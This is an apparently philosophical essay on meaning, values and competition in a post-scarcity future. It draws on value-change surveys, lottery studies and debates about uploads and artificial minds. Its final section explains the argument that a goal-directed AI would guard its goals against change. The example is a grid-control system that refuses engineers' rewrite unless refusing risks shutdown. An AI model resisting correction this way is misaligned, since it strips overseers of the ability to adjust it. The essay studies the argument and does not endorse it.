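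People may still have meaningful lives when nothing needs doing. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces something of value. If human effort is redundant, people seem unable to meet this condition. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough. Hammerton says Bostrom offers a plausible theory on which it is enough, but does not defend it against rival theories. A different *Book review*, on the website GreaterWrong, suggests that Bostrom worries about purpose because he is writing for academics in rich Western countries, and notes that he only briefly mentions the Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose. Alexander points out that most people today are getting by rather than changing the world, and that they could go on getting by in much greater comfort.

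The philosopher Agatonović (2025) argues that work has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves, and that a world run by autonomous machines puts this at risk. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) disputes the common reply that people who lose their jobs can find meaning in family, hobbies or civic life. He argues that what gives a life meaning depends on the person's history. A woman who has spent thirty years becoming a good nurse cannot simply switch to pottery, even if pottery is just as worthwhile, because it has no place in the life she has built.

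Scripter's argument is strongest for the transition he is writing about, when many people have lost their jobs while others still have them. If meaning depends on personal history, a bus driver who lost his job would grieve for it, but his great-granddaughter, born long after such jobs ended, would have no such history to lose. She would grow up caring about whatever the people around her cared about.

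Lederman reaches a similar view from his own dread of the future. He thinks meeting other people's serious needs is good in itself, and that its disappearance would be a real loss. But he also thinks it would be a strange sort of narcissism to regret the end of disease because one can no longer be a hero. People can reasonably grieve for something while knowing that it is better gone. This is compatible with most of what Scripter says, since an irreplaceable loss may still be smaller than the gains that come with it.

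### Whether chosen difficulty is make-believe

Some people will feel that artificial purposes are a pretence, however much anyone enjoys them. For example, a climber in Utopia might go up Everest on foot although she could ask a machine to put her on the summit. They would object that she is only acting out a struggle, because she could stop at any moment.

Being able to stop cannot make a struggle fake. Alexander notes that a person can already hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, yet nobody thinks today's climbers are pretending. Their legs ache and they may fail. A surgeon could stop too, by resigning, but if she walks out of an operation a patient dies, whereas a climber who turns back only misses the summit. People must be bothered that nobody would be worse off if the climber gave up.

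Alexander particularly liked Bostrom's passing mention of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse dies there because no machine comes to rescue her. She could no longer stop whenever she wished, and her fear would be real. But a risk of death makes the climb more serious without giving her any reason to make it. Such zones would also need rules for when somebody in a crevasse changes her mind and screams for help. Alexander suggests that politics, in the form of arguments over questions like this, might be another source of meaning in utopia.

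Promises come closer to meeting the objection. Suppose the uploaded violinist promises to play at a friend's wedding. She didn't have to promise, but now only the friend can release her. A machine would play more accurately, but it would not be keeping her promise. She therefore has a purpose that she chose, can't abandon at will, and can serve only through her own effort. The purpose would still be hollow if the friend didn't care who played, because they would both know that he would release her as soon as she asked.

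So a great deal rests on what other people want. Bostrom's argument in the interview is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Anna wants Ben to have what he wants.
2. Ben wants Anna to do a certain thing herself.
3. A machine could do the same thing, but then Anna would not have done it.
4. Anna therefore has to do it herself if she is to get what she wants.

Anna's effort really is a necessary means to something she cares about, so a world containing such wishes is not completely post-instrumental. Her case also partly addresses the worry about Metz's condition, because she produces something of value that no machine could have produced.

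People could invent these wishes just to keep each other busy. Alexander describes one man pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, purely to give him something to do, and finds this gimmicky. It is, but not every such wish is like that. The test is whether the person who has the wish would still want the thing if the other person already had plenty to do. The man who made the pledge would not, because he only wanted his friend to be occupied. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom, gave a better example, a wedding speech. If the speaker lets an AI write it, the couple may be disappointed even if the speech is very good. They wanted to hear what *he* thought about them, and they would want that however busy he was.

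A wish can bind people even after the person who made it has died. Alexander's example is a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. She plainly did not ask this to give them something to do. A machine can store every photograph of her, but it cannot remember her in her grandson's place. Some philosophers doubt that anything can benefit the dead, but the grandson might still think he owes it to her to remember her.

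### Traditions, and friends who might prefer a machine

Traditions work in a similar way, with a community in place of Ben. Bostrom points out that if people built robots to perform their rituals, they would not have kept the tradition going, just as nobody can fast on Yom Kippur by sending a robot. Alexander worries that very intelligent beings might settle which religion, if any, is true. If none were, the rituals would lose their point, and if one were, going to church might feel like filing a tax return. It is doubtful that rituals would lose their point if no religion were true, since plenty of people who do not believe in God keep religious festivals because their parents did.

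A more basic difficulty is that a tradition gives a purpose only to people who want it to continue. Lederman describes Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps where chestnuts were once so important that one village has a street called Via del Pane, or "bread street". The local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and chestnuts dried and then boiled. Only people can keep a dialect alive by speaking it, so machines could not have taken over that purpose. The young people gave it up anyway. They drive up to the summer pastures, and some buy their chestnuts in shops. Their grandparents, who remember being unsure of their next meal, do not want the old days back.

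Personal wishes may outlast customs that grew out of hunger, and there could be a great many of them. If fifty people each wanted one evening a month with the violinist, she would not have enough evenings. But they would have to keep wanting her company rather than an artificial companion's. Bostrom expects artificial companions to become very good company, some of them perhaps conscious, and he wonders whether the preference for human friends is a habit of the generation that grew up without artificial ones. Greenberg said a friend had recently told him that she still preferred discussing her problems with him to discussing them with an AI, though she could not say the same of all her friends.

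## How human values have changed as want declined

Whether people would still want one another's company if machines offered something better is partly a factual question, but nobody has lived in such a world. The nearest evidence comes from people whose material needs are much better met than their grandparents' were, or who suddenly came into money. If people care about things only because they need them, these people should care about fewer things than before.

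### Inglehart's two hypotheses

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), the political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that prosperity was changing what Western Europeans valued.

The **scarcity hypothesis** is that people give most attention to their most pressing unmet needs. A man lost in a desert thinks about water. Once he has water, he wants food, then savings, and later perhaps expensive things to impress his neighbours. Inglehart believed that some Europeans had gone past this point and now cared more about belonging, beauty and ideas. The process can also reverse. He cites a conscientious objector who gradually lost interest in social welfare work after some weeks in a starvation experiment.

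The **socialisation hypothesis** is that people form their basic values in youth and mostly keep them. Inglehart's example is a miser who grew up poor and keeps hoarding long after he has enough. If both hypotheses are true, the values of a society that becomes rich will change slowly, as people who grew up poor die and people who grew up comfortable replace them.

To test this, survey firms interviewed about 10,400 people in six countries in February and March 1970. They asked each person to choose the two most desirable of four goals:

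- maintaining order in the nation;
- giving the people more say in important political decisions;
- fighting rising prices;
- protecting freedom of speech.

Inglehart later called people who chose order and prices "materialists", and people who chose political say and free speech "post-materialists". About half of those interviewed chose one of these two pairs. The table gives the percentages for the oldest group and for the youngest, who he said grew up entirely after the war.

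| | Materialist, aged 16–24 | Post-materialist, aged 16–24 | Materialist, aged 65+ | Post-materialist, aged 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 20 | 29 | 44 | 5 |
| Belgium | 19 | 26 | 45 | 2 |
| Italy | 18 | 28 | 54 | 4 |
| France | 21 | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| Germany | 21 | 23 | 56 | 2 |
| Britain | 25 | 14 | 50 | 5 |

Inglehart also used the countries' different histories as a test. Britain had been the richest of the six before the war but had grown slowly since. He therefore expected older Britons to be more post-materialist than other Europeans their age, and young Britons to be less so than most. Young Britons were clearly behind, but older Britons were barely ahead, and those over 65 only tied with the Dutch. Young Italians did not fit the pattern at all. They were among the most post-materialist, even though Italy had been the poorest of the six before the war and was still slightly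 behind Britain in 1970. Inglehart admitted he found this puzzling.

### Following the generations

The obvious objection is that young people have always cared less about prices because they have no families to feed, and that they become materialists when they do. Inglehart replied that the classes differed too much for this to be the full explanation. A working-class Frenchman of 20 had roughly the same priorities as a middle-class Frenchman in his fifties. Ageing seems unlikely to work so differently in the two classes, but a single survey could not settle the matter.

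Later surveys mostly supported Inglehart. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), he followed people born in the same years through 35 years of surveys in the same six countries. High inflation temporarily made every generation more materialist, but most generations ended the period slightly more post-materialist than they began it. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 there were slightly more post-materialists.

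Values also changed on subjects with no obvious connection to prices. The share of people in five of these countries who told interviewers that homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006.

By then, though, the shift in priorities had nearly stopped. People born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before them, and perhaps slightly less. Inglehart blamed rising inequality, youth unemployment and cuts to the welfare state, which he said had kept most people from feeling any more secure than their parents. That fits his theory, but the slowdown could have a simpler explanation, that people's priorities stop changing once they are comfortable enough.

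The change is far from worldwide. The World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, shows that countries' values had moved apart by 2022, most sharply on tolerance and obedience. The share of Australians who named obedience as a quality children should have fell from 39% when the question was first asked to 18% in the latest results, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Pakistan is still much poorer than Australia, so this need not contradict Inglehart, but it does count against the idea that everyone who gets television and the internet will come to value the same things.

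### What the critics found

Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, analysed surveys from eight Western European countries between 1973 and 1984, taking account of several influences at once. They found that education and the state of the economy at the time of the interview made a large difference to people's answers, but economic conditions in their youth had no significant effect.

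If they are right, plenty alone may not change what people care about, and a rich society that stopped educating its children might not become post-materialist. Inglehart noticed the effect of education in 1971. Because he had no direct measure of childhood security, he took education as partly a sign of how well off someone's parents had been. He pointed out that young people with little schooling were also less materialist than their elders.

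Duch and Taylor also point to surveys that found surprisingly many post-materialists in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where people had been much poorer. Inglehart answered that communist governments had provided security through safe jobs, low rents and free medical care. Duch and Taylor object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because some kind of security can always be found to explain the result. Their objection is fair unless researchers measure security separately, before looking at what people value.

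The survey question also has a problem. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt found that people became more post-materialist when unemployment rose, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. This is probably because the list of answers includes rising prices but not unemployment. Someone who fears losing their job but isn't worried about inflation has to choose something else, and may then count as a post-materialist. Inglehart and Paul Abramson published a reply that Duch and Taylor call convincing, although the result remained in some countries.

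The socialisation hypothesis has held up less well than the scarcity hypothesis. Tormos (2012), in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, applied Inglehart's own method to a longer run of surveys, from 1970 to 1999. He found that each generation's priorities had changed considerably as Europe grew richer, so adults can learn new ones. The former bus driver might therefore come to care about different things within his own lifetime.

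These disputes are about when and why values change. The four-goal question could not show whether people might stop valuing things altogether, because interviewers asked everyone to pick two goals, and someone who had lost interest in everything could have picked two at random. Inglehart stressed that most people valued all four and differed only in which they put first, so his results are evidence about the order of people's values.

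### Morris on energy

The historian Ian Morris made a related claim about a much longer period in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argued that the way a society captures energy limits how it can organise itself, and that people come to value whatever arrangement works. Foragers, who move around and own little, tend to distrust anyone who gives orders or piles up wealth. Farming societies relied on rulers and heavy labour, and most people in them thought it right for kings to command subjects and men to command women. People in societies that burn fossil fuels mostly reject both kinds of command and are unusually hostile to violence, but they tolerate a good deal of wealth inequality.

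On Morris's account, values do not simply follow wealth, since farmers captured more energy than foragers but valued equality less. So even if prosperity has made Europeans more tolerant since 1945, a further leap in prosperity might have a different effect. If machines supplied the energy and did all the work, rulers would no longer depend on the cooperation of millions of educated workers, and Morris's theory gives little reason to expect today's belief in equality to last.

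The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected, in a reply printed in the same book, that the values people hold are not necessarily the ones they ought to hold. People who hold a value think it is correct, so if peasants had believed that obedience was good only because it suited farming, she argued, they could hardly have gone on valuing it. Her objection is compatible with most of Morris's history, but it makes future values harder to predict. People who know why their ancestors came to value something can ask whether they still have a reason to value it, and their answer may not suit the way their society gets its energy.

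### People who came into money

Surveys of whole societies cannot easily separate the effect of wealth from that of schooling, peace or television. Studies of lottery winners can isolate it better, because chance decides who gets the money.

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied a large sample of Swedish lottery players. Winners immediately began earning modestly less and continued to do so, with similar reductions for men and women and across ages. According to the economists' model, someone who receives $100,000 at age 20 will earn about $17,000 less over the rest of her life, while someone who receives it at 60 will earn about $4,000 less. Winners evidently do not use most of the money to work less.

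Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 lottery players about their well-being 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared winners only with similar players who had different luck in the draw. In one lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets.

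Each $100,000 won, after tax, raised winners' life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect showed no sign of fading. The estimates for happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been due to chance. Winners were clearly more satisfied with their finances and may have been slightly more satisfied with their spare time. These results don't suggest that money left them bored or miserable. The largest decline in mental health within the margin of error was only about 0.02 standard deviations per $100,000.

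But these winners were not living in abundance. Lindqvist and colleagues estimate that a typical household in the study could expect about $1.4 million in income over the rest of a normal lifetime, and only eight respondents had won more than $1 million. Most winners still needed their wages, so their decision to keep working does not show that they loved their jobs.

In a US trial, the research organisation OpenResearch paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 similar adults $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that those who got the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They became more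 interested in starting a business but were not clearly more likely to have started one. There was no significant overall increase in education or training, though some of the younger recipients may have studied more.

It may be disappointing that people freed from some of their money worries did not turn to great projects, but the participants knew that the payments would stop after three years. It would have been rash to give up a career or begin a long course of study because of them. We would also expect people who had been short of leisure to take a little more of it. We can infer that they valued their free time, but not what they valued about it.

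Starting in 1968, John Calhoun gave a colony of mice unlimited food and water in an enclosure. The colony grew to about 2,200 animals, stopped breeding and died out. People who expect abundance to end in despair often cite this experiment, but the mice could not escape one another, so it is better evidence about crowding than about abundance. Mice also cannot respond to crowding, as people can, by building more space or agreeing on rules.

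### How far the evidence reaches

As want declined, people probably kept their values but changed which ones they put first. Europeans who worried less about prices cared more about having a say, and Swedes who won money mostly lived as they had before. These findings give little support to Keynes's fear that people would lose their purpose once they no longer had to struggle for subsistence, though none of these people were completely free of that struggle.

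Inglehart's theory also leaves open what people would value if they lacked nothing. If people turn to their most pressing *unmet* need, then Europeans in 1970 may have prized a say in politics because they had too little of it. The survey results fit the view that people always value whatever they still lack, but they fit equally well if Europeans had cared about free speech all along and hunger had kept them from attending to it. These explanations lead to different predictions only for beings who have everything, and there are no survey data on such beings.

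The evidence applies best to the bus driver. He has the same inherited drives as the people in these studies, and some of the things he wanted would still be scarce. The main uncertainty is how far one can extend a trend that has already flattened once.

The uploaded violinist would start with the same drives, and for her first few years she might behave much like a lottery winner. But unlike the Swedish winners, she could choose to stop minding what the neighbours had and to enjoy practice as much as a holiday. The lottery results don't show whether she would.

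The evidence is even weaker for the grid system. The socialisation hypothesis does not apply to it because it had no childhood. The scarcity hypothesis applies only to a creature with more than one need, and the grid system wants only a steady current, which it always has enough power stations to supply.

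## Whether moral values would survive competition and the merging of minds

The Swedish lottery winners could spend their money however they liked, because nobody would replace them with people who spent it more productively. Uploads and artificial minds might not have that freedom. They could copy themselves, and a mind that spent all its resources on copies would eventually outnumber one that also spent some on friends or music. Some writers fear that only the values that help a mind spread would survive.

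### How selection could remove a value

Suppose two groups of uploads start out equal in number. One spends everything it earns on making more copies and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little on concerts and grows by 9%. After a century the first group is about two and a half times as large as the second, and after a thousand years it is more than nine thousand times as large. This happens even though nobody has attacked the second group or persuaded its members that music is worthless.

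While growth lasts, the concert-goers' share of the population falls, but their number rises far above where it started. Growth has to stop when matter and energy run short. If the two groups then compete for a fixed supply and the other group keeps the same relative advantage, the concert-goers also decline in number and eventually disappear.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom described two ways in which such a process could end badly. Uploads might hand over one mental task after another to more efficient specialised programs, until the economy was thriving but nobody in it was conscious. Or the minds might stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play, humour and art no longer brought any advantage. People now use wit and music partly to show their abilities, and minds that could publish their test results would have less need for either.

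Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, described a more general pattern. He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for systems that everyone hates but keeps going. People in such a system compete for one thing, and each can get ahead by sacrificing something else. Once they have all made the sacrifice, nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off. For example, scientists may spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do, although total grant money stays the same.

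Alexander also gave reasons why such traps have not yet destroyed everything people care about. There are spare resources, human bodies have physical limits, businesses often compete by giving people what they want, and people can agree to stop competing. Uploads would weaken the first two safeguards, because their copies could use up the spare resources and software does not fall ill from working all night.

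### Whether good minds can copy ruthless ones

An upload who foresaw all this could postpone her concerts until the competition ended, and copy herself as fast as her rivals in the meantime. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in a 2025 talk. It relies on what AI researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, that good values carry no built-in disadvantage because anyone who holds them can do whatever a ruthless rival does. Minds that want to fill the universe with paperclips or with happiness all need energy, factories and defences, and differ only in what they finally make.

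If the assumption is true, human values could survive even if human labour were worthless. Carlsmith compares this to parents who hire a security guard because they love their children. The guard does the work on the parents' behalf. Similarly, a machine could compete on behalf of the former bus driver, who could not compete himself.

Minds that want to *use* resources also have a reason to stop wasteful races. Two such minds might burn up whole galaxies in the rush to settle others, but each would prefer a treaty that let both go more slowly. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such agreements. His main worry is an agent he calls a "locust", which cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, so it would never sign a treaty against waste. Even the paperclip maximiser would not burn a galaxy for that, since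 it could turn the galaxy into paperclips instead.

Less extreme rivals might also have an advantage over good minds, which might refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, or lose time asking whether their plans would cause suffering. Good minds that cared about the distant future would have to make sure that their successors shared their values, while a mind that was happy with any powerful successor could skip the checks. This is a serious problem for the upload who postpones her concerts, because after a million hasty redesigns her descendants might not want to hear any music.

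How much the locusts would destroy depends partly on physics. If defending a galaxy takes far fewer resources than capturing one, the locusts will get only what they reach first. One of Carlsmith's critics put the chance of this at about 80%, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith finds it remarkable that people are so confident about how wars in space would go, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify a figure as high as 80%.

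A world of locusts might not be as empty as it sounds. They would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be extremely intelligent. They might also be conscious, since Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. He is less hopeful about beauty and kindness. Some people think beauty comes with good design, as in a gazelle, but a missile is also well designed. Strong agents that cooperate need not be kind to the weak.

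### What competition has produced before

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that fierce competition does not always destroy values, since evolution is competitive and still produced creatures that love their children and care about fairness. He also pointed out that competition does not make everything alike. Plankton have competed in much the same water for a very long time, yet no single kind has replaced all the rest. When one type becomes common, others that are good at exploiting or resisting it do better, and its advantage shrinks.

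Millidge thinks many human drives exist because they helped those who had them compete. Affection wins allies who will help in bad times. Play and curiosity lead animals to discover things they did not know they needed. Anger and envy make people punish cheats and resist anyone who grows too powerful, which is roughly how a sense of fairness works. Many other mammals have versions of these drives. On his account, human societies then built ideas such as duty and justice on these drives, because groups that taught such ideas cooperated better.

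If that is right, a population of artificial minds might develop something similar, but only under certain conditions. Millidge names six.

| Condition | Why it matters | How advanced minds might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Nobody can punish a mind that is stronger than all the others together | One mind might far outgrow the rest |
| Gains from trade | Minds that cannot both benefit have nothing to agree on | One might want only paperclips and another only staples, from the same steel |
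| Possible defection | Rules against cheating are pointless if nobody can cheat | Minds might read one another's thoughts |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat has to expect that others will remember | Copying might make it unclear who did what |
| Communication | Minds need to make and explain agreements | Messages between stars would take years |
| Limited computation | Minds that cannot work out every case need rules such as "do not steal" | A mind might calculate each time whether stealing would pay |

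Millidge expects artificial minds to have better memories than people and to communicate much faster, so the difficulties in those two rows come only from copying and distance. Breaking the other conditions would have different effects. If one mind became stronger than all the rest combined, it would have little reason to cooperate with anyone. Hume thought that justice, too, requires rough equality of power. A mind that was merely stronger than any single rival would still have to fear an alliance. If cheating became impossible, cooperation would be easier, and only the values that guard against cheating would lose their purpose.

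### When honesty pays

Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a collection of excerpts from the essay, classifies overfishing and some of the essay's other examples as prisoner's dilemmas. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. For example, two minds might swap packages of data, and each can send good data or junk. If both send good data, each gets 3 points. If both send junk, each gets 1. If only one sends junk, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

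If they meet once, cheating pays, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Suppose instead that after every swap there is a chance p that they will meet again, and that each will be honest until the other cheats and will then cheat for ever. A trader who stays honest can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p),

while one who cheats straight away can expect

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p).

Honesty does at least as well as cheating when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of meeting again. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p has to be at least one half. If p is 90%, honesty is worth 30 points and cheating 14. If it is 20%, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

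Even when p is high, honesty can last but isn't guaranteed to. Two traders who each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, and neither can do better by changing alone. Honesty also fails if both know when their trading will end. If they know that the hundredth swap is the last, they have no reason to be honest in it, so they have none in the ninety-ninth either, and so on back to the first. Minds with very long lives and no fixed date of death would avoid this second problem.

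Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that niceness can win if we assume that people are 95% selfish, not 100%. In this game, that change would help only a little. If a trader gives 95% of the weight to her own points and 5% to her partner's, the chance of meeting again needed to keep her honest falls from 50% to about 47%. She would have to give her partner's points 40% of the weight for kindness alone to keep her honest with an honest partner she will never see again. Strangers rarely care about each other that much, though friends may well.

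The ability to detect cheating matters more. Suppose the chance of meeting again is 90%, but a victim who receives junk often mistakes it for an accident and stays honest. The threat of retaliation still works as long as she recognises the cheating at least one time in nine. If the chance of meeting again is only 60%, she has to recognise it at least two times in three.

### Minds that can be read, copied or merged

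Traders who could read each other's plans would have a reason to be honest even if they never met again. If each is honest only with partners who also plan to be honest, then anyone who plans to cheat gets 1 point and anyone who plans to be honest gets 3, even in a single swap. Each could end up waiting for the other to decide, but mathematicians have shown that simple programs can avoid this by searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. Honesty would still have a purpose among people who were merely rich. Minds that had no way to deceive one another would still tell the truth, but honesty might have no purpose among them and would earn little praise.

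Copying makes cooperation easier in one way and harder in another. If the uploaded violinist plays against an exact copy of herself in identical circumstances, both will make the same choice, so either both score 3 points or both score 1. That looks like a strong reason to be honest, although some philosophers object that her choice does not cause her copy's. But copying could also let cheats escape retaliation. A cheat could make a copy of herself that did not remember the crime, give it a new name, and delete herself. Her victims could then punish only the copy, who would sincerely believe she was innocent.

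Merging removes the dilemma if both sides count equally. A merged mind that cared about the total would choose honesty on both sides, which yields 6 points, over one half cheating the other, which yields 5, or both cheating, which yields 2. Unequal mergers are less safe. If one partner's aims get more than 60% of the weight, the merged mind will prefer the result that gives those aims 5 points and the other partner's aims nothing. The weaker partner could have had at least 1 point by staying separate and cheating, so she should merge only on terms that protect her share.

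Millidge expects minds to join a larger one only if it offers values they can share. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs live and trade together. He credits liberalism with much of the success of liberal societies. The comparison is encouraging as long as the minds are free to refuse, because a mind about to lose everything to a stronger one might accept almost any terms.

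Vinge thought that merging minds would disrupt morality as well as strategy. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 paper, he asked what happens when minds can copy and merge pieces of their egos, and self-awareness can grow or shrink to suit the problem. He believed that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only slow links between them. Many moral ideas do seem to require separate people. A theft requires a thief and an owner, and an apology requires someone who did the wrong and someone who suffered it. Suppose the violinist once wrote her old teacher a cruel letter. He has since been uploaded too, and they merge for an afternoon and then separate. If both remember writing the letter and opening it, it is no longer obvious who should apologise.

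Other moral ideas do not depend on where one mind stops. If a merged mind is in agony, that is bad however many people it used to be. Vinge himself thought that certain notions of ethics would still apply, and suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection, meaning how much information passes between them. On such a rule, two uploads who shared every thought would count as one person, two who exchanged a letter a year would count as two, and cases in between would be a matter of degree. That would affect what they could do to each other. The violinist may put herself through ten painful years of practice for her later career, but she may not put a stranger through them for that purpose. If she half shared someone's thoughts, whether she could put that person through them might depend on how much of the pain would be hers.

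A high-bandwidth connection between minds is not enough to make them one. A tyrant who read his prisoners' every thought would have such a connection, but the prisoners would not be part of him in any sense that excused what he did to them.

The speed of light would also keep many minds separate. Light takes about a twenty-fifth of a second to cross the Earth, so a mind as large as the planet could perhaps think about as fast as a person does. A signal would take more than a quarter of an hour to cross a mind spread around the Sun at the Earth's distance, and anyone who sent a question to the nearest star system would wait more than eight years for a reply. A civilisation that spread between the stars would therefore consist of separate minds, which could cheat or help one another much as people do, so Vinge's doubt applies best to minds that live close together.

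Vinge also hoped that competition would become gentler. Bacteria pass genes to one another, so a useful trait can outlive the bacteria that lost the competition, and when a company fails, other companies can use what its staff know. He thought post-human minds might compete in this way, with the losers continuing to take part, and that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. Knowledge is probably the easiest thing to save, though, just as a company that buys a rival usually wants its patents more than its traditions.

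### Cooperation without anyone who cares

Several critics replied to Millidge that cooperation is not what most people want to preserve. Companies have reputations, keep agreements and form alliances, but nobody thinks a company feels anything. One critic said a world of only corporations would be dead. Artificial minds might similarly trade honestly for a billion years without experiencing anything. In that case, on a hedonist view, nothing they did would be good or bad for them.

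Another objection, which would apply even if the minds were conscious, is that cooperating for profit is different from caring about someone. Suppose a trader is honest with a partner she will probably meet again, and then learns that the chance has fallen to 20%. If she was honest only for future profit, she will cheat at the next swap, but if she cares about her partner as a friend, she may stay honest. Her behavior would be the same in both cases until the odds changed.

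Evolution produced both kinds of cooperation. The capacity to love one's children evolved because it helped spread genes, but people do not usually love their children for that reason. Animals could not calculate the long-term effects of every action, so those that cared about their young did better. For anyone who wants caring to survive, limited computation is therefore the most important of Millidge's conditions. He accepts that very powerful minds might work out each time whether cheating would benefit them. They might conclude that it never would, and so build something that looked like a civilisation, but he doubts that they would have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean. His critics added that dropping a useful habit does not take superior intelligence, since a teenager who always asked her parents for lifts stops asking soon after she learns to drive.

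Mind-reading might give caring an advantage again. A trader who can look into other minds will prefer a partner who would not cheat even if cheating were profitable. A mind that really cared about her would qualify, but so might an uncaring mind that had bound itself in advance to keep its agreements. Selection would then favour reliability, and it is unclear whether caring would be the most efficient way to achieve it.

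Powerful minds might feel real affection for one another but not for anyone else. One reply to Millidge pointed to how humans, who cooperate well with one another, have treated other species. Millidge conceded that a cooperative society of machines need not include humans. The bus driver could neither trade with such minds nor punish them, so he would depend on their kindness, as he did under Hume's account of justice.

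### If competition stopped

In 2004, Bostrom proposed a singleton as a remedy, a single authority strong enough to stop minds from gaining an advantage by giving up everything worthwhile. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", something powerful enough to protect human values from all their competitors. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned, but the prospect frightens him. An authority that could prevent anyone from creating a locust could probably also prevent them from creating anything else it disliked. It might also become stagnant or incompetent, with no rival to expose its failings.

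The authority might not even end competition. Parts of a large merged mind could copy themselves at the expense of the rest, which Millidge compares to cancer. The authority would also have to survive any less restrained civilisation it met.

If competition really did stop, nothing would weed out harmful values or accidental changes to values. Imagine that each time an upload redesigns herself, there is one chance in a thousand that she permanently loses her love of music. After a thousand redesigns, about 37% of such uploads would still love music, and after ten thousand, fewer than one in twenty thousand would. If uploads were competing and loving music helped them, those who lost it would leave fewer copies, so the loss would spread less. Without competition, a value could disappear even though nobody had rejected it and keeping it had no disadvantage.

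Millidge expects this kind of drift to produce mostly strange results that nobody would value. A critic agreed with him about drift but added that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness. Millidge largely accepted this, and claimed only that competition *can* produce goodness and sometimes has in human evolution.

Still, values need not change at random when the pressure on them is removed. Western Europeans became more tolerant as they grew richer and safer, and many of them could have explained why. Uploads could also guard against accidental changes in a way people cannot, by storing an exact record of what they used to care about and comparing themselves with it every year. The violinist could see from such a record that she no longer loved an old piece as she once did, but not whether she had been damaged or had simply heard better music.

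## Whether beings that can edit their desires would keep any

The violinist's stored record would help her notice changes she never chose. As an upload, she could also deliberately change what she cares about, and she might well be tempted to, because wanting something is often uncomfortable and anyone who can switch off a want has no need to satisfy it. If every mind could do this, perhaps all of them would eventually stop wanting anything. According to a well-known argument from AI research, however, a mind able to rewrite its own goals would take great care to preserve them.

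### Why a mind might guard its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless somebody counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect their goals from change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. If someone tried to make it care about checkers too, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, reached the same conclusion. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

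1. An agent chooses among its options by the goals it has now.
2. Changing one of those goals is among its options.
3. If it still has a goal later, it will probably do more to achieve it.
4. By its present goals, keeping a goal therefore usually comes out better than changing it.
5. So it will usually keep its goals and try to stop others from changing them.

This applies only to final goals. An agent will still change its methods as it learns, so the grid system would switch from coal to wind if wind kept the current steadier.

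Suppose engineers offer to rewrite the grid system so that it wants cheap electricity instead of a steady current. The table shows how many of the next hundred days the system expects to go well.

| | Steady current | Cheap electricity | Whatever it wants by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its goal | 95 | 30 | 95 |
| It accepts the new goal | 60 | 100 | 100 |

After rewriting its desires, the system would have everything it wanted. But it declines because it must choose now, while it cares only about a steady current, and it prefers 95 steady days to 60.

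An agent in a weak enough position might accept a new goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* mentions defeated military systems, which would rather keep some of their original goals than be destroyed. Suppose that, with probability p, the engineers will respond to a refusal by switching the grid system off, and that the current will then never be steady. Refusing gives an expected 95 × (1 − p) steady days, which is less than the 60 from accepting once p is above about 37%. The system then accepts the new goal because doing so produces more steady days.

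Bostrom describes other exceptions. A mind that needs partners might make itself value keeping its promises and let its partners check that it does. A mind might also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate.

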